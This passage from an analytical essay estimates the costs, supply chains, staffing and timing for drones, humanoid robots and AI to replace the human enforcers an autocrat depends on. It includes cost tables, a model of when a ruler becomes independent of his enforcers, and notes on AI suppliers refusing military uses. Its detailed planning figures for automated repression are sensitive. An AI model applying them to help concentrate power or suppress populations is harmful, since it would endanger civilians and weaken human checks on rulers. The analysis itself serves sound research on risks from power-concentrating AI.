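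- Support costs $20,450 per drone per year, Cincinnati's annual bill divided by 22. The drone makes about 19 flights a day, so a battery good for 400 charges lasts three weeks. At $400 each, batteries add $7,000 a year.
- The humanoid costs $30,000, lasts three years and works 12 hours a day. Repairs cost a third of its price each year, and running its AI costs $1.20 an hour.

| Cost per hour of presence | Police drone | Humanoid | Officer |
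|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $10.68 | $2.28 | – |
| Repairs, batteries and support | $9.40 | $2.28 | – |
| Electricity and computing | $0.05 | $1.23 | – |
| Total with one operator per machine | $80 | $66 | $60 |
| Total with one operator per ten machines | $26 | $12 | – |

The drone and the humanoid each cost more than the officer when every machine has its own operator, but less when one operator runs two. Software that lets one person run several machines therefore matters more to the cost than a lower purchase price. The humanoid costs less than the drone in this example partly because it doesn't have to hover and its price doesn't include an American support contract.

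By the same measure, FPV drones are a very expensive way to keep watch. A $350 drone that explodes after 15 minutes in the air costs $1,400 per hour of presence, not counting the pilot's pay.

Police drones that wait for calls are also expensive by the hour, because police buy them to respond quickly and they spend little time in the air. Philadelphia's police have 21 drones, which had made nearly 8,000 flights since 2024 when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on them. That is roughly one flight per drone every two days. If each flight lasted 20 minutes and each drone cost $27,000 a year, an hour in the air would cost more than $400.

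Suppose an officer in a poor country costs $4 an hour. Even if the government paid half price for the drone and its dock and did without the radar, the machine alone would cost about $11 an hour. A ruler who used drones there would be paying extra to depend less on his police.

### Todd's $18 and what has changed

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated the cost of humanoid labour in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He assumed that a robot costs $100,000, works around the clock for three years, and needs maintenance costing a third of its price each year. He added 3 cents an hour for power and up to $10 an hour for AI. These inputs add up to about $18 an hour. AI makes up more than half of the total because Todd used the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time.

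Robot prices and the cost of running AI have both fallen since then. Todd assumed that the cost of running AI would fall by about two-thirds each year, which would have cut his $10 figure to about $1.20 by the end of 2026. With that figure and a $30,000 robot, his method gives about $3.50 an hour. However, handling people may require a more expensive robot, and no robot yet works around the clock for three years.

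Todd also assumed that each doubling of production would cut the price by 20 percent, as it did for solar panels. He estimated output at perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. Output has since nearly quadrupled, which on his assumption should have brought the price down to about $65,000. Average Chinese prices are less than half that, probably because companies now sell smaller and simpler robots as well as cheaper ones.

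The investment bank William Blair gives a higher price, about $100,000 for a humanoid today, and expects $20,000 to $30,000 only when production has grown. At $100,000, the humanoid in the table would cost $22 an hour with one operator per ten robots. The bank thinks operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. The robotics newsletter generalrobots estimates that one robot costs $26,000 a year, including light supervision. Over 4,380 hours, that is just under $6 an hour, close to the table's figure without an operator.

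### Supplying a city of one million

Police need few drones to answer calls. Fresno's police expect each dock to serve a three-mile radius, or about 73 square kilometres, so a city of 300 square kilometres would need five or six docks to bring most addresses within reach. Watching the whole city continuously would take 1,125 drones, by the earlier estimate, which would cost $70 million to buy at Cincinnati's price.

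Ukraine's factories could make 1,125 FPV drones, enough for the city, in about 75 minutes, but those have no docks or zoom cameras. Production of police drones is harder to judge. TechRadar puts China's output at around 2 million drones a year, most of them for beginners. If one in a hundred were good enough for police work, China would make 1,125 of them in three weeks. The docks would probably take longer because they are much less common.

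The number of humanoids a ruler needs depends on how tightly he or she wants to control the city. At the ratio in England and Wales, one officer for every 420 residents, a city of a million people would have about 2,400 officers. If a humanoid is present for 4,380 hours a year and an officer for 1,700, about 920 humanoids could supply the same hours. At the ratio in the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron, one soldier for every 33 Palestinians, the ruler would need about 11,800 humanoids, assuming the same hours.

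At the pace of early 2026, factories ship about 38,000 humanoids a year. Their combined output would fill the smaller order in nine days and the larger one in under four months. A buyer who could get only a tenth of that output would wait three months for the smaller order and three years for the larger. Holding a country of 50 million people as tightly as Hebron is held would take about 590,000 humanoids, or 15 years of world output at that pace.

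Production could grow much faster. Todd estimates that converted car factories could reach a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years, though he notes that some parts might become scarce and that the change could take far longer without those factories. Even without that growth, a shortage of humanoids would not delay a rich ruler for long if he wanted to control only his capital. The bigger obstacle would be that the robots on sale can't do most of an officer's physical work.

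### Who can cut off the supply

According to Vision of Humanity, China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and in the actuators that move a robot's joints, and has tightened export controls on rare earths since 2025. William Blair estimates that actuators and joints make up more than half the cost of building a humanoid. China makes about three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and the Chinese company DJI sells most of the world's civilian drones. Gasgoo reports that Chinese companies had over 97 percent of the humanoid market in the first half of 2026.

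Even large producers depend on imports. Ukraine's security council says the country now makes FPV drone components itself, but vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) lists Chinese New Year as a hidden cost, presumably because suppliers in China close for it. Unitree warned investors that tariffs and export controls could disrupt its supply of imported parts (DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*).

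A regime that imports its machines would therefore depend less on its own soldiers and more on a foreign government, most likely China's. Buyers tend to find ways around an embargo on finished drones. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through dealers in other countries. Batteries would need replacing more often than drones. With a fifth of the city's fleet under repair, the other 900 drones would wear out about 16,000 batteries a year. At $400 each, a year's supply would cost $6.3 million, so a ruler who expected an embargo could afford to stockpile them.

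Stockpiling gives a ruler less protection when the supplier controls the software. A supplier that runs the cloud service or signs the updates may be able to ground a fleet remotely, much as the tractors stolen from Melitopol were locked. A ruler could insist on running the software himself, but he would then need his own technicians. He may also see little danger in relying on China if its government wants him to stay in power. The threat is greater for a ruler who quarrels with his supplier, or whose supplier decides during a revolt that the opposition will win.

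### A low price for work the machine cannot do

The hourly price does not account for how much work a robot does in that hour. Caixin (2026) reports that Unitree's robots still go mostly to shows and research and do not yet work in factories on a large scale. Epoch AI finds that robots are commercially useful at simpler tasks such as warehouse picking, but not reliable enough at harder ones for wide use. Even at sorting parcels, the best humanoids manage about 1,000 an hour in controlled conditions, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised machines, according to The Robot Report.

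Failures raise the cost of a robot's work. If a robot costs c an hour and succeeds in a share p of its attempts, an hour of successful work costs c / p, assuming failures do no harm. Vision of Humanity cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks. At that rate, a humanoid that costs $12 an hour costs $120 per hour of successful work, twice as much as the officer. Failure is also more serious in an arrest than in a delivery, because the suspect may escape or die.

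Suppose instead that ten humanoids stand guard at ten posts and two officers wait nearby to deal with anyone who resists. The robots cost $120 an hour in total and the officers another $120, so the ten posts cost $240 an hour, compared with $600 for ten officers. That would be a large saving for an ordinary police force, but it disappears if an officer has to accompany each robot, as happened with the K5 in Times Square. Each post then costs $72 an hour, compared with $60 for an officer alone. Even with only two officers, the ruler still depends on their willingness to seize people.

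## The people who would still be needed, and the effect on timing

The US Air Force has flown armed drones around the clock for about twenty years, so its staffing is a good guide to how many people such a force needs. It counts staff per combat air patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) gives ten pilots and ten sensor operators, who work the cameras, for each Predator or Reaper patrol. Mechanics, intelligence staff, weather forecasters and others bring the total to about 170, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by the larger, unarmed Global Hawk took about 260 people, about 160 of whom analysed its pictures.

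At 170 people each, the 60 patrols the Air Force flew in 2015 would have taken about 10,000 people. Clausen writes in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* that these people came from more than 30 occupations. Automating the flying doesn't remove most of these jobs. The US Army's Gray Eagle takes off and lands by itself, and its operator steers by pointing and clicking, yet Norton reports that a company with 10 to 12 of these aircraft has about 128 soldiers.

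A city's police drones would need far fewer people because they are small, stay near home and charge themselves. In the earlier example, 1,000 drones needed only 17 pilots with the best software. But each drone would wear out a battery about every three weeks. Suppose replacing a battery takes an hour, including the drive to the dock, and each drone needs three hours of repairs a month. The fleet would then need nearly 150 hours of work a day, which would take 26 technicians working five days a week, more than the number of pilots.

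| Who remains | What they do | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots and supervisors | Approve force and settle doubtful alerts | Their drones stop using force until somebody replaces them |
| Technicians | Change batteries, make repairs, run the network | The fleet shrinks over weeks, or stops at once if they shut down the network |
| Suppliers | Provide parts, updates and AI models | The fleet wears out, or stops if it runs on the supplier's computers |
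| Guards and arrest squads | Seize, search and hold people | Arrests stop, and prisons fail within hours |
| Commanders | Choose targets and pass on orders | The fleet does nothing, or attacks the ruler |
| Informers | Report what people say in private | The government loses warning of plots, but keeps its weapons |

Informers would still be useful because cameras can't follow a conversation around a kitchen table. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and nearly 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Microphones, phone data and software that reads messages could now replace many of those informers. But even though the Stasi knew about the march in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let the roughly 70,000 marchers pass.

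### Whether fewer people means less dependence

Suppose each operator controls an equal part of the fleet and refuses orders with probability p, independently of the others. On average, the ruler loses a fraction p of his drones, however many operators he has. If p is 1 percent and 400 pilots each fly one drone, he typically loses about four drones. If four supervisors each control 100, he usually loses none, but there is about a 4 percent chance that he loses at least 100 until a replacement takes over.

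Cutting the staff therefore makes a ruler safer only if it also makes each person less likely to refuse, or makes refusals less likely to spread. Both are plausible, because he can choose 17 people himself and keep them away from the crowd, whereas in a large army a few refusals can lead to thousands more.

Rulers have long tried to achieve this with people. In *Coup-Proofing*, a 1999 article, the RAND analyst James Quinlivan described how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave important posts to relatives and members of their own sect or tribe, built a second army to balance the first, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. In 2011, Bahrain's Sunni monarchy put down a largely Shia uprising with few defections from its security forces, which were mostly Sunni and included many recruits from abroad.

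Such methods can also fail. Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) compares rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran. It finds that when a ruler favours one ethnic group, soldiers from that group tend to stay loyal, while the others have more reason to leave. Loyalty that depends on individual rewards can collapse once soldiers expect the ruler to lose. Both happened later in Syria. After 2011, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, most of them Sunnis, while units led by President Assad's fellow Alawites kept fighting. In December 2024 the whole army collapsed within two weeks, days after Assad had raised career soldiers' pay by half.

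Automation would make recruitment by loyalty easier. A ruler from a small minority may have too few of his own people to fill an army but enough to staff a control room. With a good satellite link, he could also hire foreign pilots who never enter the country, whereas Bahrain had to house its foreign recruits.

But a small, trusted force can also overthrow the ruler. In July 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard detained the president, and the army backed the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. If four supervisors on a night shift control all the armed drones in a capital, those four may be able to do what the battalions did.

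A ruler can't protect himself fully against both refusal and betrayal. If either of two supervisors can release a weapon, both have to refuse before an order fails, but one traitor is enough to misuse it. If both have to approve, a traitor needs an accomplice, but either supervisor can block an order. Software could forbid attacks on the palace, but then the ruler would depend on whoever wrote the software.

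A ruler would also have to keep replacing his drone pilots. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) reports that the US Air Force had filled only 1,320 of 1,652 drone pilot posts, despite offering retention bonuses of up to $35,000. Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020) reports that the US command in charge of most combat aircraft expected to replace 30 percent of its drone pilots each year. At that rate, a ruler with 17 pilots would need about five new ones a year, which seems manageable, especially as simpler drones take much less training than a Reaper.

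### Whether distance makes people more willing to kill

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 65 percent of volunteers went on to the highest voltage. This fell to 40 percent when he was in the same room, and to 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Distance from the experimenter, by contrast, reduced obedience. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers went on to the highest voltage.

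A drone control room keeps operators far from their victims and close to their commanders, so these results suggest they would probably be more obedient. Some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues found a similar effect of distance in 2017. Their volunteers used a machine that they believed killed ladybirds, and they tried to kill more when they controlled it from another room than when it was beside them.

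Evidence from actual drone crews is harder to interpret. The crews who attacked civilians in Kherson could see them on video and kept attacking. In 12 of GAO's 14 focus groups with American crews, participants said they liked being able to affect front-line combat every day. But the American crews had chosen the work and stayed in it, and they were mostly attacking foreigners thousands of kilometres away, while a police pilot might be watching his own street.

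People who only carry out surveillance can also refuse. In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, signed a public letter refusing to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. The unit's work continued without them. Distance probably makes refusal less common, but nobody has measured by how much among police operating machines remotely against a crowd of their fellow citizens.

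### Suppliers as a point of refusal

AI companies can also refuse. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, let the Pentagon use the model but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use it for any lawful purpose. After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which shut it out of military contracts.

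He had done this under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance at home violates fundamental rights. It was considering a further appeal.

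*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the ruling in Anthropic's favour leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier. In a similar case, Microsoft cut off cloud and AI services in September 2025 that Unit 8200 had used to store and search recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

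A ruler needs only one willing supplier, so one company's limits protect people only if its rivals have similar ones. He could also run an AI model that anyone can download, which no company could switch off. A supplier's refusal would hurt him most during an uprising, when he might have only days to find a replacement.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several companies, and never letting one person direct enough of it to seize power. An AI model trained this way could refuse an order, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but doing so takes effort and may alert others to the leader's plans.

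### Holding a hostile population

The strongest historical objection to rule by drone is that armies have usually needed large numbers of people on the ground to control a hostile population. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared the number of soldiers and police with the number of residents in several places.

| Place | Soldiers and police per 1,000 residents |
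|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the policy change of October 1945 | 2.2 |
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, against Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | About 20 |

By the same measure, the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron has about 30. Quinlivan argues that the size of the force depends on the population and hardly on the number of rebels, because the force has to protect and control people wherever they live. At 20 per 1,000, a city of one million needs 20,000 soldiers and police, far more than a ruler could choose personally.

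The figure of 20 later became a rule of thumb. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan applied it to Iraq in an updated analysis and calculated that a population of 25 million would require 500,000 foreign troops. The occupation never had half that many, and a long insurgency followed.

But the rule is uncertain. Quinlivan called his cases suggestive and wrote that enough troops are necessary for success but don't guarantee it. In *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, McGrath says the figure rests on questionable assumptions, and Moore (2013), in *Counterinsurgency force ratio*, questions how useful such ratios are. A later statistical estimate for the American military gave a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 and 75 percent at 40. If that is right, a force at twice Quinlivan's ratio would still fail about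 a quarter of the time.

The ratios also count people rather than tasks. Suppose soldiers spend three quarters of their time watching, patrolling and standing guard, and machines take over all of that work. The requirement would fall from 20 people per 1,000 residents to five, but a city of one million would still need 5,000 people to search homes, make arrests and talk to residents.

Ruling by fear does not necessarily take fewer people than winning support. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies fighting rebels abroad need more troops per resident if they rely on coercion than if they try to win people over. Occupied Germany had fewer soldiers per resident than many peaceful countries have police, presumably because most Germans had accepted defeat.

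Legitimacy, meaning people's belief that a government has the right to rule, is therefore part of the objection. In the comments on the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one person argues that a ruler whose robots can secure the mines needed to build more robots hardly needs the population's consent. Another replies that no number of robots could secure the mines against a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or drive out nearly everyone. Each seems right about a different kind of ruler. A ruler who lives off a few guarded mines could leave much of the country ungoverned, but one who relies on taxes and workers needs millions of people to cooperate every day.

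The war in Ukraine shows that a small number of people can do much of the killing. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* (2026) reports that Ukraine's dedicated drone forces make up 2.5 percent of its military and get credit for 35 percent of hits. In Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones of all kinds account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Ukraine still needs the rest of its army to hold territory, even where most residents support it.

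No government has tested whether a dense network of machines could replace most of the soldiers in Quinlivan's examples. The armies he studied had no face recognition or drones, so their ratios can't show that 20 per 1,000 will always be necessary. Given these ratios, though, anyone who expects a few hundred operators to hold a hostile country should explain who would do the rest of the work.

### A simple model of timing

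For each task of coercion, let T be the date when machines can do it with so few people left that the ruler can trust them all. If every task is essential, he stops depending on ordinary enforcers only when the slowest task is ready:

date of independence = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If some tasks can make up for others, he doesn't have to wait for all of them. Give each task a weight w for its importance, so that the weights add up to 1, and let a be the share of the task that machines can do. He is independent once

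w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ ≥ θ

where θ is the share of coercion he needs to stay in power.

Suppose watching and warning make up 40 percent of present coercion, force at a distance 30 percent and custody 30 percent, and that machines are ready for them after 2, 6 and 15 years respectively. These numbers are only illustrative. If every task is essential, the ruler waits 15 years. If he can survive on 70 percent of present coercion, he waits 6 years, and if he can survive on 40 percent, he waits 2.

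A ruler who needs machines to cover 80 percent has to wait until they can handle custody, unless he can replace some of it. If fines, ankle tags and exile replaced half of imprisonment by year six, machines would cover 85 percent by then, and he would wait nine years less. Much of the disagreement about general-purpose robots is therefore about θ, which depends on how hostile the population is and what the ruler wants from it.

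A ruler who needs only deterrence mainly has to buy, install and connect cameras, gates, drones and databases that already exist. Chula Vista took about three and a half years to cover the whole city with drones, largely because it needed permission at each stage. A ruler who needs no permission could probably move faster, although one short of money might take longer. The ruler would still need people to watch the screens, but they wouldn't have to shoot anyone.

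This date matters only while few people test whether he will act on his warnings. Once a large crowd ignores them, as in Leipzig, he has to use force or give way.

**Deterrence and suppression.** The timing here depends on autonomy software. Drones can already drop tear gas and explosives, but by the earlier estimate a fleet of 1,000 needs a staff of 168 pilots when crowds gather. A ruler who can find 168 loyal pilots and 26 loyal technicians may not have to wait for better technology. A ruler who trusts only 20 people needs software that can handle most of a riot by itself and spare those who obey, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such software.

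Better software may not be enough either. The crowd in Dhaka kept advancing under fire, so a ruler with perfectly obedient drones could still lose.

If the ruler also has to arrest and imprison large numbers of people, the timing depends on dexterous robots. That work takes thousands of staff, and he can't replace most of them until robots can handle people who resist and factories make enough of those robots. But if he holds only a handful of prisoners, a few trusted guards are enough, and the timing again depends on autonomy software.

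Enforcers may act before any of these dates if they expect to be replaced. The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's standing infantry, and by the 18th century they could depose him. When Sultan Selim III trained a new army on European lines, they joined a revolt that overthrew him in 1807. In 1826 they mutinied against another new corps, but this time gunners loyal to Sultan Mahmud II shelled their barracks and killed thousands.
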